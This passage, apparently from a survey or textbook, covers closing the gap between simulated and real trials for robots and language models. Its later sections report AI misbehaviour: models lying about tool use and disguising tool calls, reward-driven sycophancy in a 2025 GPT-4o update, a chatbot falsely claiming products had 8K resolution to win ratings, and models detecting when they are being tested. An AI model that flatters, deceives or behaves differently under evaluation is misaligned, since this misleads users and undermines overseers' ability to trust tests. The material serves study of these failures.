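2. Run the policy three times on the real robot and record what the sensors observe.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different parameters, and measure how far each simulated recording $\tau_\xi$ is from the real one.
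4. Shift the distribution towards the parameters that gave the closest match, and return to the first step.

The fourth step solves

$$\min_{\phi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{\phi'}}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\phi'}\,\|\,p_\phi)\le\epsilon$$

where $D$ adds up the differences between the recordings at each time step, with more weight on the observations that matter most. The limit on the KL divergence keeps the new distribution near the old one, because the policy learned under the old one and may behave erratically elsewhere. Suppose the car's braking parameter has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the real value is 3. If the standard deviation stays fixed and $\epsilon=1$, one update can move the mean by at most $0.5\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The mean would reach 3.29 after one update and 3 after two.

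SimOpt's real runs are paired trials, but they need no reward measurements because the method compares only observations. In the simulator, the policy chooses its own actions instead of repeating the recorded ones. Chebotar and colleagues chose this approach because in one of their tasks they could not reset the simulator to the real state halfway through a run. The robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole, and they could not track how the rope was bending.

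The robot missed the hole at first. After two rounds of SimOpt, which used six real runs, it succeeded in 90% of 20 test trials. A different robot had to open a real drawer. Before the update, it pushed too hard on the handle with one finger and its gripper came open. After one round and three real runs, it succeeded in all 20 trials. These tests are small, so the 95% interval for the first result is about 70% to 97%, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. SimOpt used even fewer real runs for fitting and did most of its work in simulation. Each update to the distribution used 9,600 simulated samples on a cluster of 64 graphics processors.

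SimOpt can match the recorded motion without finding the right physics. In the peg task, the fitted values for the flexibility and damping of the robot's joints were correlated, because an error in one could compensate for an error in the other. Two different pairs of values might both reproduce the recorded swings but produce different motion in a faster one. Keeping a distribution over the parameters instead of a single best estimate preserves some of this uncertainty, as long as the distribution does not shrink too far around the few runs that produced it.

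### Deciding when to leave the simulator

Using a few real runs to check a simulator predates SimOpt. Chebotar and colleagues cite the earlier transferability approach of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010), which searches for robot controllers that both perform the task well and transfer well to reality. Suppose one controller walks 10 metres in simulation and 3 on the real robot, while another walks 7 and 6.5. A search based only on simulated distance would choose the first, but adding transferability as a goal favours the second. The search thus avoids behaviour that depends on the simulator's faults, without correcting them.

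Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, let an algorithm decide whether the next test should be simulated or real. Their method tunes a small set of controller settings $\theta$ to minimise a cost, such as a robot's tracking error. It treats the real cost as the simulated cost plus an unknown error:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\theta)=C_{\text{sim}}(\theta)+C_{\text{err}}(\theta)$$

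The method treats the real cost as the simulated cost plus an error, and represents each part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a curve along with its uncertainty. Suppose that, for one group of settings, the simulated cost has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, so the real cost has a variance of 5. Repeated simulation can remove only the 4, whereas a noise-free real test would remove all 5. The model assumes that similar settings have similar costs, so each test also reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings.

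The algorithm picks the test expected to give the most information about which settings are best per unit of effort. If a simulation takes one minute and should yield 0.1 bits, while a real test takes ten minutes and should yield 0.6, the algorithm runs the simulation. After several simulations, the next one might yield only 0.02 bits, so the algorithm switches to the real test. This extends Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose tests one at a time when each takes a lot of time or effort. On a real cart that balances a pole, Marco and colleagues' method found good settings with fewer physical experiments than Bayesian optimisation without a simulator.

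Unlike SimOpt, this method needs someone to measure the cost in each real test. If engineers measure what they really want, the error term includes the reward gap as well as the simulation gap. The method suits a controller with a few settings much better than a neural network with millions of weights.

### Eureka, DrEureka and a robot that would not walk

Language models can now write reward functions, which makes it easy to tune a reward to a simulator's faults. Eureka gives a language model the simulator's code and a description of the task, and the model writes several candidate rewards as programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, scores the policies on the task in simulation, and returns the scores to the language model, which writes improved candidates. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on a real Unitree Go1, the same kind of four-legged robot as in the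 power-use study. The robot was meant to walk forward at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track, but with the policy trained on Eureka's reward, its forward speed was 0.0 metres per second.

Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka selects rewards by that score, so it tends to drop terms that would penalise such behaviour. DrEureka adds safety instructions to the prompt. For the walking task, the language model is told that the policy will run on a real robot, that the body should stay level at a height of 0.34 metres, and that the legs should move smoothly and stay within their limits. It then has to balance these requirements against speed when it writes the reward.

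DrEureka also chooses the domain randomisation. It tests the policy trained on the new reward while changing one physical parameter at a time, and records the range over which the policy still succeeds. It then gives these ranges to the language model, GPT-4 in these experiments, which decides which parameters to randomise and by how much. For example, GPT-4 selected only the lower half of the range for bounciness, on the grounds that the task doesn't involve bouncing.

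| Reward | Randomisation | Real speed (m/s) | Distance on 5 m track (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instructions | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Full ranges in which the policy succeeded | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 versions | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, best of 16 versions | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

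With the new reward, the robot walked instead of standing still, and randomisation made it walk faster. The average of the 16 versions is a fairer estimate of the method's performance than the best one, because Ma and colleagues identified the best by testing all 16 on the robot. They could not have ranked the policies in simulation, since each had trained under its own randomisation distribution. When GPT-4 chose the randomisation without the measured ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved so jerkily that the team counted their speed as zero. Many immediately triggered the robot's power cut-off.

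Real feedback during tuning didn't guarantee a better result. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that repeatedly test policies on the robot and adjust the randomisation. Starting from the same measured ranges, these methods produced speeds of 1.46 and 1.28 metres per second. They took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka, and required the robot to run intermediate policies that could have been unsafe.

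The method also worked on tasks with less accurate simulators. With DrEureka policies, a robot hand rotated a cube by an average of 4.67 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for a human-designed policy, but dropped the cube sooner on average. The four-legged robot also had to balance on a yoga ball, which the simulator treated as rigid. It stayed on for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 in the laboratory. A person supported the real robot with a strap, while the simulator added random disturbances, so the longer time in the laboratory doesn't mean the real task was easier.

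DrEureka's safety instructions change the reward to compensate for a problem with the simulator, where the robot can strain its motors without consequence. The change also matches what the designers want, which is a robot that doesn't burn out its motors. This match is less clear in the cube task, where the prompt asks for a rotation of about 0.25 radians per second because the simulator sometimes reported extreme speeds. That target would make less sense if the simulator were fixed.

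Researchers rarely measure whether success in a simulator transfers to reality, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) of programs that language models write for physical systems. Eureka's result on the walking robot shows how much such a measurement can change how a reward is judged.

### Training the simulator against the worst policy

SimOpt makes the simulator match the behaviour of the current policy. Further training produces a different policy, which may find errors that the current one never encountered. Dann and colleagues therefore want a simulator that predicts the return of every policy the agent might learn. With the reward fixed, their objective is

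$$\min_{\text{simulators}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\tilde R)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi,\tilde R)\big|$$

which makes the largest simulation gap of any policy as small as possible. They describe this as a game in which one player improves the simulator and the other looks for the policy whose return it predicts worst.

Developers normally train a simulator to minimise its average prediction error on recorded data. This average can be low even when the simulator is badly wrong in one important place. For the agent that has to pass through a windy gap in a wall, suppose the simulator's error is 0.1 in the gap and zero elsewhere, and 1% of the recorded steps come from the gap. The average error on the recorded data is 0.001, but it is 0.05, fifty times as much, for a policy that spends half its time in the gap. Dann and colleagues' guarantees contain a constant for this ratio, and they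 become useless when the recorded data miss places that a policy can visit.

Training a simulator for average accuracy can also improve the wrong things. Dann and colleagues imagine a room with a television that shows static. A simulator with limited capacity might lower its average error by modelling the static better and the robot's movements worse. It could leave out the television and still predict returns.

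Searching every possible policy for the largest gap is impractical. Dann and colleagues replace it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, which they call the Error-MDP. The agent acts in the real environment, but its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error $e(s,a)$. They measure this error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the predicted next states to make them match the real ones. In the notation used here, they prove that

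$$\max_\pi\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\tilde R)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi,\tilde R)\big|\ \le\ \gamma L\,\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{real}}}\big[e(s,a)\big]$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the total future reward can change with distance between states. If $L=5$, $\gamma=0.99$ and even the best error-seeking policy finds an average error of only 0.02, then no policy's return is off by more than about 0.1.

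The error-seeking policy also selects the next real data. A second network, the critic, estimates the simulator's error by learning to distinguish real next states from predicted ones. The policy learns to reach places where that estimate is high, and training on data from its runs makes the simulator more accurate there. The policy then searches for errors elsewhere, and the cycle repeats. In the windy-gap example, the early rounds collected most of their data in front of the gap.

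The theorem gives only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call the relation between the two problems a duality. The policy that finds the most prediction error need not be the one whose return the simulator predicts worst. If the simulator can't reproduce the static on the television, the error-seeking policy may keep returning to watch it, even though it has no effect on the reward. The bound would then be high even if the simulator predicted every return correctly.

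The experiments are small, and in all of them a program stands in for the real world. One set used five standard control tasks, from a pendulum to a two-legged runner, and the simulators' initial data included few examples from sensitive regions such as joint limits and ground contact. The new method reduced error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error fell in four tasks but rose in the pendulum task, from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the conventional simulator trained only on the initial data while the new one kept collecting more. The team could also sample any state and action, which nobody can do with a physical robot.

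A second set of experiments is more relevant to transfer. Each method collected a million steps from the "real" environment, and the researchers then trained a new policy entirely in the resulting simulator. Across five runs on each of four simple tasks, policies from the new method came close to the best possible real return in all four, while those from a conventional method failed in three. The methods differed in both their data and their training loss, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

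A million steps would be a lot for hardware, about 56 hours of continuous movement at five actions per second, a typical rate for a slow robot arm. The error-seeking policy could also be dangerous, since it is designed to visit places where the simulator is wrong, including any where the simulator fails to predict a collision. Engineers would have to restrict where the policy could go, and the guarantee would then cover only policies that stay within those limits.

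### When no setting of the simulator fits

Some simulators have no combination of parameters that matches reality. In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot hammering a nail whose friction is high and varies along its shaft. They argue that a simulator can still show which situations lead to success, even if it is wrong about the exact movements needed to reach them.

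Their method takes a value function from the simulator. This function, $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$, estimates the total future reward from each state, with later rewards discounted. On the real robot, they add the change in this value to the ordinary reward $r$:

$$\bar r=r(s)+\gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s')-V_{\text{sim}}(s)$$

Suppose the simulated value is 2 with the hammer on the table, 5 with it raised above the nail, and 1 with it beside the nail. With $\gamma=0.99$, raising the hammer earns about 2.95 immediately, even though the nail has not moved. Swinging it from there to beside the nail earns about −4.01. The robot therefore gets useful feedback on every step and can learn from real experience which motor commands raise the hammer.

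Over an unlimited number of steps, the added terms would cancel out and leave the best policy unchanged. Yin and colleagues instead optimise only $H$ steps at a time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\bar r_t=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^H V_{\text{sim}}(s_H)-V_{\text{sim}}(s_0)$$

The simulated value of the final state, $V_{\text{sim}}(s_H)$, stands in for all later rewards. A small $H$ makes learning in the real world fast but relies heavily on the simulator, while a large $H$ relies more on real rewards. The method's main theoretical guarantee requires that in every real state some action leads towards states with a high enough simulated value. That condition fails if the simulator assigns a high value to a route that is blocked in reality.

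The team tested five real tasks on a Franka arm: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Policies transferred directly from simulation did badly on all five, even with heavy randomisation. Two methods that fitted the simulator's parameters to small amounts of real data also did badly, which supports the claim that poorly chosen parameters were not the only problem. With the new method, the robot reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour of real practice (at most 18,000 steps at five actions per second), and 70% at insertion within two hours.

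In separate tests, a second simulator took the place of the real world. The choice of $H$ made little difference to a walking task but a large difference to a peg-insertion task, where small errors in the simulator mattered more. Yin and colleagues' method uses real experience to correct the policy, not the simulator's physics. That experience must include a measured reward, which the team obtained by tracking each object's position with cameras. If the reward function is wrong, both the measured reward and the simulated value will steer the robot towards the wrong result.

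### Weighting imagined experience

Updating a learned simulator with new data doesn't make all of its predictions equally good. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) presents MERL, which gives imagined experience more influence when the simulator has been reliable. It works with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulator has a network that predicts future images and a small reward model that estimates progress from those images.

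After each update, MERL runs the simulator from the starting points of stored recordings, using the recorded actions, and measures the errors in the predicted images and progress scores. These errors set the length of imagined runs and the share $\rho$ of imagined data in the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal L_{\text{real}}+\rho\,\mathcal L_{\text{imagined}}$$

Imagined runs are shorter when the simulator is poor, because the reward model judges predicted images and the errors in those images build up. MERL also uses another network to estimate the error in each imagined segment, since most of these segments have no real outcome to compare against. Segments with lower estimated errors are more likely to be used in training and have more effect on it. In tests against known outcomes, the network's estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual errors, and 0.64 further into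 imagined runs.

The main results come from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks with altered conditions. Even the "real" data in this experiment came from a conventional simulator.

| Training method | Average success on LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|
| "Real" data only | 77.2% |
| Fixed learned simulator | 73.3% |
| Learned simulator with updates, no reliability weighting | 76.2% |
| MERL | 79.7% |

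Adding imagined data without weighting it by reliability did slightly worse than adding none, even when the simulator kept improving. MERL outperformed training without imagined data by 2.5 percentage points and reached high success levels in 10.9% fewer rounds of training, though each round needed extra computation.

The physical evidence is limited to two tasks, putting a block in a box and a lid on a pot. The researchers trained each policy on 50 recorded demonstrations per task and tested it 20 times on each. MERL succeeded in 32 of the 40 trials, compared with 24 for the updated simulator without reliability weighting and 22 for training without imagined data. Its advantage over the unweighted simulator is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 0 to 40. A version of MERL that ignored errors in the progress score succeeded in 31 trials, so the physical tests can't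 show whether checking that score helps. The robot also didn't learn further during these trials, so they don't test the cycle of acting, updating and retraining that MERL used on the benchmark.

### Which to repair

Improving the simulator does not fix a wrong reward. If engineers modelled every driver on the motorway perfectly but kept mean speed as the reward, the policy would still block the ramp, and the simulator would correctly predict the resulting speeds. This accuracy might even make the exploit work more reliably on a real road.

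Changing the reward to hide a simulator's error has a different weakness. Suppose the car with poor brakes learns in the faulty simulator and overshoots a real junction by 26 metres. Engineers then change the reward so that the car aims to stop 26 metres early, but leave the braking parameter uncorrected.

| Approach speed | Simulated stopping distance | Real stopping distance | Result with the changed reward |
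|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 28 m | 38 m | Stops 17 m early |
| 25 m/s | 78 m | 104 m | Stops at the junction |
| 35 m/s | 153 m | 204 m | Overshoots by 25 m |

The new reward passes every trial at 25 metres per second and fails at other speeds. Correcting the braking parameter would fix all three cases, because the parameter describes the cause of the error.

Fitting the simulator can also hide the real cause of an error. If the car brakes poorly because the road runs downhill and the simulator has no slopes, system identification will set the simulated braking force too low. The fitted value will predict stopping distances correctly downhill but wrongly uphill. Trials under varied conditions help expose either kind of false repair, so a few runs at different speeds and in both directions would be more useful than many repetitions of one.

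A new reward term is reasonable when it describes something the designers want and the simulator can't easily represent. Measured battery current in the quadruped study is a good example, because low power use was a goal in its own right. A useful test is whether the designers would still want the term if the simulator were perfect. They would still want a penalty for wasted power, but not an instruction to stop 26 metres early.

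If both the reward and the simulator are wrong, it usually makes sense to correct known reward errors before using many real runs to correct the simulator. If a faulty reward makes the car park on the ramp, the recordings show how other drivers react to a parked car, but little about how they make room for a merging one. People can also find many reward errors in simulation, without any real runs, unless the simulator is so inaccurate that the behaviour they judge could never happen on the road.

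## Language models: simulated deployment and real use

It is hard to simulate what people ask a chatbot, how they react to a poor answer and what they do with the advice, though there are no physical effects such as braking or friction to model. The earlier terms still apply. The proxy reward is usually a reward model, often combined with other signals. The simulator is a set of test conversations, or a second language model that plays the user. A real trial is live use, in which users write the prompts and someone measures the result.

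### Regenerating real conversations

Developers often test a new model on prompts that they wrote by hand or that caused trouble before. Such prompts put the model under pressure, but they can't show how often something will go wrong in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied an alternative at OpenAI, which they applied to four models of the GPT-5 series:

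1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model, the candidate, write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and let another language model count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
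5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Let $h$ be the conversation so far and $a$ the reply. If $B_c(h,a)$ is 1 when the grader finds misbehaviour of type $c$ and 0 otherwise, the forecast estimates

$$\sum_{h}\mu_{\text{old}}(h)\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h)\,B_c(h,a)$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}(h)$ is how often the conversation arises with the old model. The rate after release has $\mu_{\text{new}}$ in its place. The forecast therefore goes wrong if people bring different conversations to the new model, or if the new model's own replies take conversations somewhere else. It also goes wrong if the candidate behaves differently in the test set-up than in the product, for example because a search tool returns different results.

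The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The team excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about finished work.

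### Predicted and observed rates

The main test used GPT-5.4. The team finalized its forecasts after the release because it had improved the method in the meantime, but it did so before looking at the outcomes. The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
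| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. When the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, it also predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts.

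Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. On the score the team had chosen in advance, the forecasts did not beat that assumption on average, but they came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where developers most need a forecast.

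The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. They predicted that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own later conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the product's, and has since changed it.

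Real use also changes from week to week. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those periods. Recent conversations therefore probably give a better forecast than a long history.

Sample size limits what the audit can find. The team assumed it would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which should cover anything more common than about one in 35,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

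Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases. This accuracy is enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but WildChat contains little of the tool use that has since become common.

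### Tools and long tasks

When a model edits files or sends requests over a network, its next step depends on what the tools return. The old conversation doesn't contain the results of commands that only the new model would give. An unreleased model shouldn't get those results by acting on live systems, because it could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model four aids: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge, GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating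 model had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

That is a strong result for one judge, but the judge, GPT-5.4, also produced the simulated responses, and a more capable model might notice differences that it missed. The aids help least when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, because the recorded session is then of little use.

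The method can also miss harm that builds up over many exchanges, because it regenerates only the next reply. In early experiments the team saw no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but those forecasts concerned faults that a grader can see in a single reply. In an account of safety for models that work on long tasks, OpenAI argues that a test should match real use in the mix and length of its tasks. It also recommends checking both whether each action is allowed and what outcome the whole sequence of actions is working towards.

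### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a perfect forecast covers only what the graders measure. OpenAI learned this a year before the deployment study, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

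OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

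The update went through three kinds of test before its release:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a small live test, some users received the new model, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.
- Expert testers who spent time talking to the model did not report sycophancy as such, but some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

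OpenAI released the model because its numbers were good, despite a vague unease about it. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then announced that behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even when the live test looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models early. The same account gives no results from these plans. The later deployment study tracks two related faults, encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, but has no category for sycophancy in general. Its forecast for emotional reliance in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of three.

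The small live test had almost no simulation gap because it used real people and the real product. It failed because it measured users' approval at the end of a conversation, which is a proxy for whether the conversation did them any good. A similar proxy had also shaped the training, so the test was least likely to reveal the fault that the training had encouraged. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

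### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

This problem is well known in medicine, where doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as blood pressure that they use in place of survival because it changes sooner. Sometimes the surrogate predicts survival and the treatment improves the surrogate, but treated patients die more often than untreated ones, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

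The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The CAST researchers first gave patients a drug and checked that it suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to continue the drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the outcome for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

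The likely explanation is that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also set off fatal heart rhythms, which counting extra beats does not measure. Every patient in the comparison had already passed the surrogate test. Testing ten times as many patients but still counting only extra beats would have made doctors more confident in a harmful treatment.

An invented chatbot shows how the numbers can fit together:

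| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 60% | 90% |
| Satisfied users whom the advice helped | 80% | 50% |
| Dissatisfied users whom the advice helped | 30% | 20% |
| All users whom the advice helped | 60% | 47% |

With either model, satisfied users are more likely to have received good advice, so anyone who checks will find that the two are correlated. Yet the new model raises satisfaction by 30 points while helping fewer people, because it has learned to satisfy users without helping them. Correlated proxies generally fail this way under optimisation, but here the proxy is the result of the real trial. The developers can discover the problem only by measuring the quantity in the last row, at least for a sample of users.

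### Feedback after the consequences

The last row is often hard to measure because the consequences arrive late. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating them during training. In ordinary training from human feedback, an evaluator rates a conversation as soon as it ends and so has to guess how the advice will turn out. In RLHS, a simulated customer first acts on the advice, a language model then generates the consequence, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing it.

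The argument for this concerns what the chatbot can influence. Let $U$ be the benefit to the user and $s$ the true state of affairs, such as whether a television really has the resolution that the user needs. In slightly simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U\big]\qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U\big]$$

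where $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is what the evaluator believes after the conversation and $P$ is the simulator's estimate. The chatbot's words affect $b$, so it can raise the first value by making the evaluator too optimistic. They don't affect $P$ if the simulator never sees the conversation. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's estimates, even where they are inaccurate.

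That removes one way to cheat, but an inaccurate simulator can still do harm. If it wrongly treats one brand as reliable, a chatbot that steers customers to that brand will get good feedback even if it is honest about everything else. The simulator's errors then have the same effect as any other fault in a proxy reward.

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In the shopping task, the customer needs a certain feature and can ask the chatbot about three products. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays \$500 when a suitable product was available for \$400 scores 0.8. In the main experiments, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator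 of consequences.

When the team trained a chatbot on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for instance, to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When feedback came after the simulated purchase instead, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the chatbot said that no television on offer met the requirement.

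Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people recruited online, 100 for each chatbot. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
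| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The gap of 0.05 in the first row is well within chance for groups of this size, so a live test that measured only that row would have found no difference between the chatbots. The other rows show large differences. The participants were real people, but the shop was simulated, they spent no money of their own, and the chatbots' answers came from a prepared set. The requirement was also a single feature that anyone could check. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and that outcome is much harder for a simulator to predict than the resolution of a television.

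### How simulated users differ from people

RLHS uses a simulated customer in training, and many tests of language-model agents also use simulated users. In τ-bench, a popular test, the agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

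The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Differences in how the simulators and people wrote may explain the gap. In the recorded conversations, GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49%, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers tended to supply all their details at once and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people left things out and complained. Better language models did not reliably simulate people better. When the team told one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled them less overall.

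The study also compared the program's verdicts with the customers' own. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the customers judged 71% successful. They judged a third of those that it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Neither verdict is the true objective, because a customer may not notice a wrong entry in the database, and later audits have found faults in some of the tasks and their scoring.

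Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied which people the simulators represent. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, chosen so that an agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, close to the agent's 45% with American participants, but the rates differed much more on individual groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

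Part of this may come from the selection of tasks, because each rating rests on only five simulated runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 31%, it has a 16% chance of failing all five. But selection can't explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 51% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were much further from the second group's. Changing only the model that played the user moved the success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67% to 76%. Two laboratories with different simulated users could therefore get success rates for the same agent that are further apart than those of many new models and their predecessors.

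Zhou and colleagues still recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then checking the conclusions with real people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. If researchers draw those tasks at random within each group, the results can also serve as paired trials to correct the simulated average.

### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A motorway controller that sees only speeds and gaps has little opportunity to behave differently, but a language model reads the whole conversation, which may contain signs that it comes from a test.

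*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It reports the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's series the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) detected the distinction between tests and real use in the internal activity of all six models it examined, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models develop this distinction without being trained to.

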